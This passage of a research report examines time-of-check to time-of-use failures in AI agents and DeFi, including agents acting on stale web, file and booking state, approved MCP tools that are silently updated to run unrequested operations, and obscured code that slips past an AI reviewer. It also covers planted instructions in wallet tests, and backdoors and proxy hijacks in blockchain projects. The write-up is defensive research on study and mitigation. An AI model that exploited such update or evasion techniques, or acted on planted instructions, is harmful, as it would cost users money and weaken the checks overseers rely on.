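With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds and a gap of 0.13 seconds, the calculated maximum success rate is 2.6%. In real trials, a change at a fixed time succeeded in 2 of 1,000, and a change at a random time succeeded in 3 of another 1,000. These rates are about a tenth of the maximum, perhaps because real planning times don't follow the simple pattern the formula assumes.

This protection depends on whoever controls the page not knowing when the agent will act. The owner of the puzzle contract did know, because the solver's pending answer was publicly visible. An agent that runs the same kind of check before a blockchain transaction would still be exposed to changes made after it sends the transaction.

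Desktop agents have a similar gap between checking and acting. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks and found an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the click, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Comparing a fresh screenshot with the old one took less than 0.1 seconds. This stopped the wrong click in all 180 trials with a visible change, but was almost useless in the 45 trials where the change was not visible. Xu's attacker could already run software on the user's computer, which is more access than most counterparties have. Xu decided against asking a model to look again because that would take about 5 seconds, nearly as long as the original gap, and the screen could change in that time too.

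### Do newer models look again?

Several tests from 2026 use much stronger models than GPT-4o. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which something changes partway through and makes the original plan fail. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of them. Hui and colleagues name acting on an outdated state as a dominant cause of failure. In one pattern, an agent repeated the same call after a route had closed instead of checking what had happened. But the tasks also require the agent to work out why its plan failed and make a new one, so the overall score doesn't measure stale-check failures alone.

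*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested that failure directly in a simulated workplace. In its clinic task, the agent uses email, a calendar and a booking site to find a suitable appointment. After the agent has seen where a session will take place, the site changes the location without announcing it. The agent could still go back to the original page, which would show the new location.

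Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 cases. When the confirmation step included a reminder to verify the session and a link to the page, it booked correctly in 2 of 16 and followed the link once. When the confirmation step showed the new location directly, it booked correctly in 15 of 16.

The insurance task gave a very different result. Here the agent approves a claim, and the policy's limit changes after the agent has read it. The correct payment is

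approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit).

Suppose someone claims $1,000 with a deductible of $100, and the limit falls from $800 to $600 while the agent is filling in the form. The agent should approve $600, but one that uses the old limit will approve $800. Opus 5 rechecked the policy without prompting and was right in all 10 cases. When the approval page displayed the current policy, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 1 correct case in 10 to 9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 5.

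The wording of the tasks may explain why Opus 5 did so much better on insurance. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that the policy might change, and the clinic instructions had no such hint. The samples are small, with one run per case in each condition. Opus 5's improvement in the clinic task remains statistically significant after correcting for the paper's twelve main tests, but Sonnet 5's doesn't.

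Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, studied files instead of bookings. They altered a fact in a document, let the agent read it, and then immediately restored the original. The agent then had to answer a question that depended on the fact. It could reopen the file but was not told to. When the files did not change, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly, so stale information seems to account for every error in the other conditions.

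| Model | Task | No help | Reminder or alert | Current information supplied |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | Clinic booking | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Insurance claim | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Insurance claim | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Insurance claim | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Changed files | 20 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
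| GLM 5.2 | Changed files | 15 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Changed files | 24 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The perfect scores for changed files come from Concord, a program by Liu and colleagues that records the source file for each piece of the agent's information. When a file changes, Concord either updates the old text or removes it and prompts the agent to reread the file.

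Warnings helped much less than current information in both studies, and Jiang and colleagues' instruction to be careful didn't help at all. An agent's owner would therefore be unwise to rely on telling the agent to check for changes. But supplying current information requires someone to know that it has changed and be willing to pass it on. Concord detected every change because it was connected to the program that edited the files. Liu and colleagues suggest that Concord could repeatedly query outside sources, but they tested it only on local files. Unlike a clinic, which has good reason to show a patient the new location, a counterparty that profits from the old information has no reason to correct it.

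Most tests of AI agents wouldn't reveal whether the agents act on stale checks. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that several widely used benchmarks count an irreversible action, such as a payment, as correct if it completes the task, even if the information behind it later proves out of date.

### Tools that change after a user approves them

Agents also rely on tools that other people write and update. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call outside programs. A user typically approves a tool once and then lets the agent use it for months. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* calls this authorization "checked once and trusted forever", and treats it as the same underlying defect as acting on an old view of a file or web page. It also notes that researchers who study MCP and those who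 study time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) failures don't cite each other, although checking again just before use might help with both.

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an approved tool changes. They wrote simple tools, such as one that tidies text, and had seven agent programs accept a harmless version. They released an update under the same name that still did the job but also did something the user had not asked for, such as altering an unrelated file. They used fake credentials and their own test services, so nobody was at risk.

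All seven programs, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, let the new code run with the old version's permissions. Across all tests, the unrequested operation succeeded 97.6% of the time, and the agent completed 95.9% of its legitimate tasks. Some programs asked for confirmation before each call, but this established only that the agent was allowed to use the tool, not that the tool's code was unchanged since the user accepted it.

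A more careful model would not have prevented this, because the extra operation ran inside the tool and the model received only the expected result. Kan and colleagues also tried updates that left the code harmless but added a request for an extra step to the tool's description. Those updates achieved their aim in only about 20% of tasks, because the model usually didn't take the extra step.

An approved tool's code can change while its address, name and description stay the same, just as a proxy contract's code can change while its address stays the same. Kan and colleagues recommend tying approval to the exact code that someone examined, so that any change cancels it. They also recommend limiting what the tool can do when it runs, because a developer's genuine signature on an update identifies the source of the code but doesn't show that it is safe.

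Most updates are useful, so cancelling approval after every change has a drawback. Kan and colleagues tested whether a program could accept small changes automatically and send large ones for review, using 40 legitimate updates and three harmful ones. A threshold loose enough to accept all the legitimate updates also let through two harmful ones, and a threshold strict enough to stop all three harmful updates blocked 22 legitimate ones. Size was a poor guide to harm because harmful code can be short.

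An AI reviewer rejected 98.3% of the harmful updates when it could read the code, but only 6.7% after Kan and colleagues obscured the code. Running each update in isolation and watching its behaviour flagged all 30 harmful runs, including those with obscured code, and none of 30 harmless ones. But this method missed an update that behaved well during the test and differently in ordinary use, as the fake wrappers did when their switch was off. In a separate test on long documents, each trial took almost two minutes, which might be acceptable for an occasional update but not before every call.

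The harmful updates in these experiments were artificial, but similar ones have happened in ordinary software. Kan and colleagues cite two cases in which people had accepted the software while it was harmless. A maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library used on many Linux systems, spent about two years gaining trust before adding a backdoor. An attacker became a maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and then added code to steal cryptocurrency.

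Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project before working on it, and Anthropic has fixed two flaws related to this check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had answered. Until version 2.0.65, a malicious project could also obtain private data, including access keys for Anthropic's models, before the user had confirmed trust. In both cases, Claude Code acted before the check was complete, rather than relying on an outdated check. Kan and colleagues tested version 2.1.284, which came after both fixes, and found that permissions granted to a tool still applied after its code changed.

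An approval can also go stale when the approved file hasn't changed. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) looked at files that control software releases and depend on other files in the same project. In 296 of 542 sets of changes, the approved file stayed the same while files it relied on changed. As with the lending contract that relied on an upgradeable price source, an approval would have to cover those other files too. Asking an agent to list them may not be enough, because the study got five different lists for a single task.

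The action itself can also change after approval but before it is carried out. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), scripted tests included four ways of altering or reusing an action after a person had approved it. All four succeeded every time when the approval didn't specify the action's effect. A design that tied the approval to the effect stopped all four.

### How AI agents compare with trading bots

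A trading bot can check a price and sign a transaction within a fraction of a second. The browser agents that Jiang and colleagues describe typically spend 5 to 15 seconds on each reasoning step. If a price changes once a minute, at a random moment, the chance that it changes in the 10 seconds after the check is 1 in 6, compared with about 1 in 460 for a gap of 0.13 seconds. An AI agent trading on Ethereum would also have to wait for a block after reasoning, so its total gap could easily be 20 seconds.

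Hui and colleagues compared four models with and without explicit reasoning, and three adapted to changes substantially better with it. Longer reasoning may therefore improve an agent's decision, but it also makes it more likely that the situation will have changed by the time the agent decides.

Judgement might also help an agent notice that something is wrong. A model that reviewed the jaredfromsubway bot's trades might have flagged that the wrappers had stopped collecting deposits. Opus 5 returned to the insurance policy unprompted, which is the best evidence here that a model can be this cautious, but its 0 of 16 in the clinic task shows how little an owner can rely on that caution.

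Other studies are less encouraging. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that agents consistently find unexpected, relevant information and then ignore it. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) finds that current agents still have limited ability to adapt when the hidden rules of their environment change. None of these tests involved a counterparty trying to look normal, which would presumably be harder to handle. A later section describes a case in which a clean simulation misled an AI reviewer.

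*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined what happens when someone edits a file after a coding agent has read it. Claude Code's built-in writing tool blocks the agent from overwriting the newer version, but those of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI do not. All three allow the overwrite if the agent writes through the command line instead. In practice, the models usually reread the file before writing, which prevented most of the damage, but nothing in the software required this.

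Ordinary code is better suited to that final check, because it runs every time and takes a fraction of a second. A model is probably more useful earlier, in working out what the decision depends on. For the ticket, the model would read the user's request and record that the price must be no more than $600, and a simple program would compare that limit with the current price just before the purchase. If the model left out a condition, such as the travel date, the program would not check it.

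## Can the check and the action be made one step?

Even if a program compares a ticket's price with the user's limit just before buying, the price can still change in the short gap between the check and the purchase. Programmers have two long-established ways to remove this gap. They can bind the action to the thing the program checked, so that nobody can substitute something else. Or they can make the action conditional, so that it takes effect only if the situation is still acceptable at that moment.

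### Why a very short gap can still fail

*Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008) describes a 2004 proposal by Dean and Hu that accepts a short gap between the check and the action. A privileged Unix program would open a file only after a process that forces an attacker to win several races in a row. If the chance of winning one race is p, the chance of winning K of them is p^K, so with p at 1 in 10 and seven races, the attacker's chance is 1 in 10 million.

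The following year, Borisov and colleagues showed that an attacker could win every race. They used a file name that led through a maze of directories, which made the system's lookup slow, and they could watch how far the lookup had got. This let the attacker lengthen the gap between the check and the action and see when it opened. That raised p to almost 1, so adding more races no longer helped. Hu conceded that they had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme.

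Tsafrir and colleagues then built a defence that withstood these mazes, and even a hypothetical attacker who always knew what the program was doing. Still, the episode is a reason to be wary of any protection that relies on the counterparty not knowing when the agent will act, including the browser agents' check just before each click.

### Binding the action to the thing itself

The Unix remedy is to open the file once and do everything else through the file descriptor, which nobody can repoint. But Tsafrir and colleagues point out that a file can be marked as readable by everyone and still be off limits to a user who isn't allowed into the directory that holds it. A program that checks only the open file would wrongly let that user read it, because that check doesn't cover the permissions of the directories in the file's path.

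For a contract or a software tool, the usual equivalent is a code fingerprint, or hash, which is a short value calculated from the code. In practice, any change to the code produces a different value. The agent records the fingerprint of the version that it or an auditor examined, and refuses to act if the current code's fingerprint doesn't match. Developers do something similar when they pin a tool to an exact version instead of accepting the newest one, but this helps only if nobody can publish different code under the same version number.

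A fingerprint would have revealed the replaced proposal at Tornado Cash. But like any comparison of code, it misses new settings and other changes to stored data, such as the false balance at Munchables. It also misses changes to a proxy's logic contract or an outside price source unless the agent fingerprints those too.

A file descriptor doesn't protect a file's contents either. Bishop and Dilger point out that this doesn't matter to a program that is about to overwrite the contents. An agent dealing with a contract usually does need that protection, because the contract's stored numbers determine what the agent receives.

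The comparison also has to happen inside the transaction, or the admin could still upgrade the contract while the transaction waits for a block.

### Making the action conditional

Web servers have offered conditional requests for many years. MDN's *HTTP conditional requests*, a guide for web developers, explains that a server can attach a version tag to a page or record. A program that wants to change the record sends the tag back with its request. The server makes the change only if the record still has that tag, and otherwise returns an error.

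The main purpose of the condition is to prevent lost updates. Suppose two people open the same wiki page and each edits a copy. Without the condition, whoever saves last overwrites the other's work, and neither of them knows. With it, the first person to save succeeds, and the other gets an error and can compare the two versions.

The condition requires an exact match, so it has the same drawback as the rule Zheng and colleagues tested, which blocked any action whose record had a new version number. MDN also describes a looser comparison that ignores differences such as a new advertisement, but the condition for changing a record doesn't use it.

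The server must also compare and save in one step. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026), a draft that no standards body has adopted, would apply this to background jobs and administrators' tools as well as ordinary users. Otherwise, one of them could change the record between the comparison and the save. Agents are also likely to meet websites that offer the same article as a page for people and as data for programs, each with its own tag. Under the draft, a tag from one is not a valid condition for changing the other.

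A conditional web request works only if the counterparty enforces it. On the mailing list of the group that maintains the web standard, Thomson (2025) agreed that a server has no obligation to support the condition. Jurkovikj warns that a server may ignore a newer type of condition it doesn't recognise, so a program should rely on one only if the server has announced support for it. An honest clinic could use such a condition to reject a booking based on an old location, but a dishonest seller could ignore it.

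On a blockchain, an agent can attach a post-condition (a requirement on the result) to a transaction. The test runs as part of the transaction, and if the result fails, the transaction has no effect except that the sender still pays the network fee. This works against a dishonest counterparty only if the test is in code the counterparty can't change. If an upgradeable exchange tests its own results, for example, an upgrade could remove the test.

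### Selling 10 ETH with a minimum

Suppose an agent wants to sell 10 ETH, and an exchange quotes 25,000 USDC. The agent accepts a tolerance of 1%, so it attaches a minimum of

25,000 × (1 − 0.01) = 24,750 USDC.

| What happens after the quote | USDC the agent would receive | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| The price rises by 1% | 25,250 | The sale goes through |
| Nothing changes | 25,000 | The sale goes through |
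| The agent loses 0.9% | 24,775 | The sale goes through |
| The exchange raises its fee from zero to 30% | 17,500 | The transaction is cancelled |

The agent doesn't need to know what changed or who changed it. A code fingerprint would have missed the new fee if the exchange kept it as a setting. The minimum also lets welcome changes through, so it works like Zheng and colleagues' safety test.

The tolerance is also the amount the agent is prepared to lose. Anyone who can read the pending transaction can see the minimum and try to take the difference, up to 250 USDC here. Sandwich traders make their money this way. A tolerance of zero would leave them nothing to take, but any ordinary fall in the price would then cancel the sale.

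A minimum protects the agent only as well as the quote it is based on. If the 10 ETH were worth 30,000 USDC but a dishonest exchange quoted 25,000, the sale would go through and the agent would lose at least 5,000 USDC.

The minimum can also go stale, so traders often add a deadline after which the transaction can't take effect. Suppose the agent offers a low network fee and the sale waits for hours while the market value of 10 ETH rises to 28,000 USDC. The minimum is still 24,750 USDC, so the agent could lose more than 3,000 USDC. With a deadline of a few minutes, the sale would have expired before the price rose that far.

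Ghosh describes minimum outputs as the most widely used checks of this kind in DeFi, but each one covers only a single token in a single trade, not other tokens in the wallet or permissions that remain afterwards. An agent can limit those permissions by granting an allowance for only the amount a trade needs. But the contract might not use that allowance during the trade, as the jaredfromsubway bot's owner discovered, so the agent also needs a post-condition that none of it remains.

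### Choosing the right conditions

The conditions an agent needs depend on the contract and the agent's goal. Holler, Dübler and colleagues (2026), in *On Identifying Sound Conditions for Frontrunning Resistance*, reviewed 287 smart contract audits that reported 393 weaknesses to frontrunning, in which an attacker gets a transaction processed before a user's. In 55% of these cases the attacker would make no immediate profit, so a tool that looks for profitable attacks would miss them.

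Holler and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from a contract's code alone whether its users are safe, because that also depends on how they use it. Their program reads a contract and works out conditions for its users, and they prove that a user who follows these conditions is safe from frontrunning. While testing the program, they found two contracts that were still vulnerable after developers had tried to fix them in response to an audit.

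A condition can cancel a transaction but can't ensure that it succeeds. In one of Holler and colleagues' examples, people propose candidates for a vote, and each candidate needs a unique ID. An attacker who watches for new proposals can keep someone off the ballot indefinitely by registering a dummy candidate under the same ID first each time.

A condition on a transaction also cannot make revealed information secret again. In another of their examples, a miner copies the answer to a puzzle from a pending transaction and claims the reward. The solver in Luu and colleagues' puzzle contract could make the transaction conditional on a reward of at least 100 coins, but the answer would already be public by the time the transaction was cancelled.

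Some wallets now attach conditions for the user. MetaMask's newer simulation, for example, cancels any transaction that doesn't match its preview. In *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, developers propose a way to confirm that a simulation used genuine blockchain data, so that a hacked data provider couldn't fake the preview. They acknowledge that the data may still change before the transaction runs, and to handle that they rely on smart accounts, wallets that are themselves contracts and can test a transaction's result. Hu and colleagues suggest that wallets could warn users about contracts prone to frontrunning. Warnings would be easier to add but would leave a gap between the check and the action.

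### Signed purchase terms

Ordinary online shopping has no blockchain to cancel a bad purchase, so designers of agent payment systems rely on signatures. The best-documented example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026.

A purchase begins when the agent fills a cart at a merchant's site. The merchant then signs a checkout. According to AP2's guide to a related shopping standard, the checkout lists the items and the total price, including tax and shipping. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the signature as a signal that the merchant will fulfil the order.

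The user, or the agent acting within the user's instructions, approves the purchase by signing two documents. The Checkout Mandate authorises the merchant to complete the order, and the Payment Mandate authorises the payment. Both contain a fingerprint of the signed checkout. If the merchant changes the price afterwards, the new checkout has a different fingerprint and the old approval doesn't apply to it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to check that the fingerprint matches, and the payment processor to check that the payment is for this checkout.

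If the user is away, the agent signs the final purchase under conditions the user signed earlier, such as a budget and a list of acceptable products and merchants. The merchant and the payment provider must check the purchase against those conditions with ordinary code, not a language model. In Jiang and colleagues' ticket test, a signed budget of $600 should have led the payment provider to reject the $700 purchase, even though the agents never noticed the new price.

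An approval signed in advance can also go stale. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and a sample approval in the documentation lasts one hour. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) addresses a related problem in the earlier version of AP2, where someone could reuse a valid approval or apply it in the wrong context. Version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against reuse.

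*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out a more basic limit: the signatures protect the terms only once someone has signed them. If a hostile merchant or tool gives the agent false information while it is filling the cart, a bad purchase can still get a valid signature. The paper lists 48 threats to AP2, rates eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrates attacks that cover all eight. The researchers had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so their results show what an attacker could do, not how often such attacks happen.

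The signatures also can't make the merchant deliver. An advance approval identifies products by ID, but the merchant controls what it ships. A buyer who receives the wrong item would have strong evidence of what the merchant agreed to sell, but AP2 leaves others to handle disputes.

### How Proof-Gated Signing works

Proof-Gated Signing, Ghosh's design for AI agents that trade on a blockchain, extends the minimum from one token to a whole wallet. The agent can only propose transactions, because a separate program, the guard, holds the signing key. The wallet is a smart account that can test results.

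Suppose the agent proposes the same sale of 10 ETH, with ETH at $2,500 and USDC at $1. The guard simulates the sale and records that 10 ETH would leave the wallet and 25,000 USDC would enter it. It also records any allowances that would remain, what approved payees would receive, and who would own any of the wallet's contracts afterward.

Next, the guard tests these effects against the owner's spending policy. In Ghosh's tests, the policy accepted a loss L only if

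L ≤ 0.03V + $25,

where V is the value leaving the wallet, apart from payments to approved payees. It also capped total losses at $5,000 per session. Other rules banned payments to unapproved accounts, remaining allowances for untrusted contracts, changes of ownership, and transfers of any token for which the guard had no price.

The guard then turns the simulated result into post-conditions. For this sale, the wallet may give up at most 10 ETH, must receive at least 24,750 USDC (1% less than the simulated amount), and may not lose any other token the guard tracks.

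Before signing, the guard has to prove that every result allowed by these post-conditions satisfies the policy, even if its prices are wrong by up to 0.5%. In the worst case for this sale, ETH is worth 0.5% more than the guard assumed, USDC is worth 0.5% less, and the wallet receives only the minimum. The loss is then

(10 × $2,512.50) − (24,750 × $0.995) = $498.75.

The policy allows a loss of (0.03 × $25,125) + $25 = $778.75, so the guard signs. If the proof had failed, the guard would have tried again with no tolerance before refusing to sign.

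This part uses a solver, a program that either proves a claim for every value in a range or finds a counterexample. Ghosh acknowledges that a simpler program could check this policy by testing the extreme values, but expects the solver to be useful for more complicated policies.

The wallet makes the sale and tests the post-conditions in a single transaction. If the exchange has raised its fee to 30% in the meantime, the wallet would receive only 17,500 USDC, so the transaction is cancelled.

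### What the guarantee covers

Ghosh proves that any completed transaction satisfies the value policy, whatever changed after the simulation. Nobody can insert another transaction between the sale and the test, so a completed sale must have met every post-condition, and the guard has already proved that any result meeting them satisfies the policy.

The proof assumes that the guard and the wallet work correctly and that the agent has no other way to sign. It also assumes that the tokens the guard tracks report correct balances, that true prices are within 0.5% of the guard's figures, and that the policy reflects what the owner wants. The guard will enforce the owner's limits even if they are too loose.

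Some things fall outside the guarantee. The guard doesn't track collectibles or investments that have no readable balance. It also doesn't detect permits, which are signed messages that can grant an allowance without a transaction from the wallet. For allowances it hasn't detected and some indirect transfers of ether, it relies on the simulation alone.

The guard also blocks some legitimate transactions. Its ban on tokens without a price would exclude many new tokens, so it would suit a company treasury better than an arbitrage bot. It would also block a deposit into a genuine bridge, because the money leaves the wallet and nothing comes back in the same transaction. The owner would have to approve such deposits separately.

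### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh wrote 260 test scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 harmless, and ran them on a simulated blockchain. The harmful ones included fake invoices, hidden transfers, and exchanges that changed their code or fees after the check. The comparison included an allowlist (a fixed list of approved contracts, actions and recipients) and a guard that simulated transactions and checked them against the policy but attached no post-conditions.

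| Defence | Harm prevented (140 cases) | Harmless cases completed (120 cases) | Changes after the check stopped (50 of the 140) | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0 | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | 10 | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy only | 57.9% | 97.5% | 0 | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | 50 | $42,000 |

The 50 cases in which something changed after the check explain most of the difference between the full guard and simulation alone. The allowlist, which checks only addresses, missed 40 of them because the contracts involved were on the list. It stopped the other 10, in which the admin of an upgradeable exchange pool replaced the pool's code, only because that pool was not on the list. Ghosh notes that an approved pool would have been just as dangerous if someone could upgrade it.

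With the full guard, post-conditions cancelled the transaction in 40 of the 50 cases. In the other 10, an attacker read the post-conditions in the pending transaction and looked for a profitable trade that would satisfy them, but found none. Without the guard, the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time. This result depends on the exchange's 0.3% fee, the size of the trades and the 1% tolerance. Under other conditions, an informed attacker could take up to roughly the full tolerance.

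Ten of the cancelled transactions were payments in a token whose owner could raise its transfer fee. The wallet sent the right amount, so a test of the wallet's balance found nothing wrong, but the payee would have received only 10% to 70% of that amount. An independent audit had found that the first version of the guard counted the intended payment instead of the amount received. When Ghosh switched off the test of what payees received, all ten attacks succeeded.

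In all nine failures, the agent lost money slowly, over 20 to 30 trades with a pool that took about 1.8% each time, which the policy allowed. The guard could only stop the losses when they approached the session limit, and by then the attacker had taken between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with between $5,700 and $10,800 without the guard. An attacker who could return in later sessions would get a new limit each time.

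The session limit also blocks some honest trades, because ordinary fees count towards it. In a separate test of 200 random harmless transactions over five sessions, the guard passed 183. It correctly refused 4 that would have failed anyway, but the session limit blocked 9 and the limit on losses in a single trade blocked 4. When the exchanges' prices drifted from the guard's fixed prices, only 155 passed. An owner would therefore need a reliable, current source of prices, and would have to choose between tighter limits and fewer interruptions.

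The direct effects on speed and fees are small. A typical decision took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and the extra tests raised a transaction's network fee by a median of 46%. With ETH at $2,500, that increase would be about 10 cents when the network is quiet and $3 when it is busy.

Ghosh designed both the guard and the tests, and warns against reading 93.6% as an estimate of how well the guard would work in practice. The results are more credible because Ghosh measured harm by what attackers gained, not by whether a transaction broke the policy, and wrote some of the attacks to exploit the guard's limits. But nobody outside the project has yet supplied attacks, and the study didn't measure how often harmful changes occur between the check and the action in real transactions. The result for changes after the check is the most convincing, because it follows from how post-conditions work and not only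 from the choice of scenarios.

### When a clean simulation misled an AI reviewer

Ghosh also tested an AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, on 120 of the scenarios. The reviewer read the user's request and the proposed transaction, then decided whether to allow it. In half of the tests it also received the simulation results. It stopped 58.3% of attacks with or without those results, though not exactly the same attacks.

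The simulation helped when the counterparty was dishonest from the start. The reviewer caught a fake exchange pool in 5 of 5 cases with the simulation, up from 1 of 5 without it. The reviewer also allowed 98% of the harmless transactions, up from 85%.

The simulation seems to have made the reviewer more likely to approve an attack when the counterparty changed afterwards. The reviewer approved the attack through the upgradeable pool in 2 of 5 cases without a simulation and in 5 of 5 with one. The simulation ran before the upgrade, so its clean result was accurate then but no longer applied after the change. This plausibly explains the difference, but five cases are too few to measure the size of the effect, and all the reviews came from one model.

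*ChainClaw* (2026) describes an agent framework that requires a simulation before every blockchain transaction and then has a language model reconsider the risk. The model also looks at the address's history and market conditions, which may make it more cautious, but a simulation that shows no problems could still mislead it.

An AI reviewer can notice risks that a simulation doesn't show. Without the simulation, Ghosh's reviewer rejected all five sandwich attacks because the agent was about to make a large trade with no minimum. The guard that relied on simulation approved all five because nothing had gone wrong yet. The reviewer also rejected harmless trades with no minimum, which is reasonable caution.

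In another test, two Claude models operated a wallet themselves in 20 short episodes, some of which included planted instructions. Both ignored a false invoice but proposed depositing money in a fake bridge described in the documentation. The guard refused the deposit, whereas the AI reviewer had allowed the equivalent transaction every time because it looked just like a deposit into a real bridge.

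### Money left with a counterparty

A one-step check protects an exchange that is complete when the transaction ends. Suppose the agent sells its 10 ETH safely and then deposits the 25,000 USDC with a lending service. It receives a token that records the deposit, and every post-condition holds. A month later, the service's admin upgrades the contract and takes the money. The agent didn't make that transaction, so it couldn't attach a condition to it. It could require its own withdrawal to return at least 25,000 USDC, but if the money is gone, that condition can only cancel the withdrawal.

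## What can monitoring catch, and how much warning does it need?

Once an agent has deposited money with a lending service, it can only watch the service and try to withdraw before a harmful change takes effect. An agent that has left an allowance open is in a similar position, although it can cancel the allowance with one transaction.

### What an agent can watch

Most of an admin's actions leave a record on the blockchain. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that fixes where proxies store the addresses of the logic contract and the admin. A monitor can read both addresses after every block and raise an alarm if either changes. But many proxies don't follow the standard, and Ebrahimi and colleagues say that developers lack tools for finding proxies both quickly and on a large scale. Their method identifies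 a proxy by its behavior in real transactions, so it finds only proxies that people are using.

| What to watch | Where it shows | Warning before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change queued in a timelock | The timelock contract | The length of the delay |
| Upgrade without a timelock | The stored address of the logic contract, and often an event | None |
| New admin key or extra privileges | The contract's stored data | None without a timelock, but the change may come long before a theft |
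| New setting | The stored value | Only if a timelock covers settings |
| Unused allowance | The token's own contract | The allowance is visible while it remains open, but nobody has to announce using it |
| Stolen key, altered website or new written terms | Nowhere on the blockchain | None there |

An upgrade with no delay, like the one at Humanity Protocol, gives users no advance notice. A monitor might detect the pending transaction, but the sender can prevent that by submitting it privately. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (2022), a study of incidents from 2018 to 2022, found at least 18 in which attackers used a private service to send transactions directly to miners.

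### How much notice is enough?

Monitoring can save a deposit only if

notice > time to detect + time to decide + time to withdraw.

The investment contract in Marx's 2019 ConsenSys Diligence article locks an investor's ether for 24 hours, and he suggests announcing any new code 48 hours ahead. Suppose an agent deposits just before such an announcement. It checks for announcements once a day and takes an hour to decide, so it may take up to 25 hours to react. By then the lock has ended, and the agent can withdraw 23 hours before the new code applies.

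The lock doesn't add to the time the agent needs to exit, because it starts with the deposit and runs while the agent is still unaware of the change. A withdrawal queue starts only when the agent asks to withdraw, so the queue's full length adds to the reaction time. With a seven-day queue, 48 hours' notice is too short even for an agent that reacts instantly. Its money would be under the new code for five days before the queue ended, and the new code might cancel the withdrawal.

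| How the service holds the money | Money out if the agent reacts in 5 minutes | Money out if the agent reacts in 25 hours | Does 48 hours' notice help? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 24-hour lock from the time of deposit | After 24 hours | After 25 hours | Yes, in both cases |
| 24-hour withdrawal queue | After about 24 hours | After 49 hours | Only the faster agent |
| Seven-day withdrawal queue | After about 7 days | After just over 8 days | No |

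These times assume that the agent had already deposited when the announcement came. An agent that deposits 30 hours after the announcement has 18 hours of notice left and a 24-hour lock, so it can't get out in time. So an agent needs to check for queued changes before it deposits as well as afterwards. Withdrawals may also take longer than a service's documents state if many users try to leave at once.

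### Compounder Finance

In 2020, Compounder Finance's users had 24 hours' notice of a change that let its developers take their money. Compounder pooled users' tokens and invested them through contracts called strategies. CoinDesk reports that Compounder's token contracts dated only from 10 November and that its developers used pseudonyms.

A firm called Solidity Finance had audited the strategies. According to Rekt's *Compounder Finance*, normal strategies contained checks that stopped the project's controller contract from removing users' deposits. After the audit, the developers added seven strategies without those checks. They put the change through a public 24-hour timelock, then used the new strategies to transfer the deposits to themselves.

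Rekt lists eight stolen assets worth $12.46 million in total. CoinDesk gives $10.8 million, probably from an earlier and less complete count.

The auditor told CoinGeek that its report disclosed the developers' power to replace strategies and linked to the timelock "so users would know where to watch". CoinDesk says nobody passed this warning on outside the development team. The auditor's account seems more likely, because Rekt, which also obtained the auditor's messages with the developers, says the warning was in the audit report.

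The auditor described the timelock as "clearly unmonitored". Rekt concludes that 24 hours was too short, but the theft is weak evidence for that, because a week's delay would not have helped either if nobody was watching. An automated hourly check of the timelock would have left about 23 hours to decide and withdraw.

Deciding whether to leave would have been harder than detecting the change. Compounder regularly added strategies, so an alert about seven more would have looked routine. To recognise the danger, an agent would have had to compare the new code with the audited code and notice the missing checks. It could instead have followed a rule of leaving whenever unaudited code entered the queue. That would have worked here if withdrawals were quick enough, but it would also mean leaving before many harmless changes.

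### The hidden proxies of 2025

In July 2025, researchers disclosed a series of attacks in which an intruder secretly took control of proxies as their developers set them up. Dedaub, a security company that investigated the attacks, calls the method "Clandestine Proxy In the Middle of Proxy", or CPIMP, in *CPIMP Attack*. Security Alliance's *The CPIMP Backdoor* (2026) says the attacks affected dozens of DeFi projects.

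A new proxy needs an instruction that sets its logic contract and admin. Some developers published the proxy in one transaction and sent the instruction in another. The intruder's instruction ran first and placed a second proxy between the developers' proxy and the real code. The developers' instruction then appeared to succeed.

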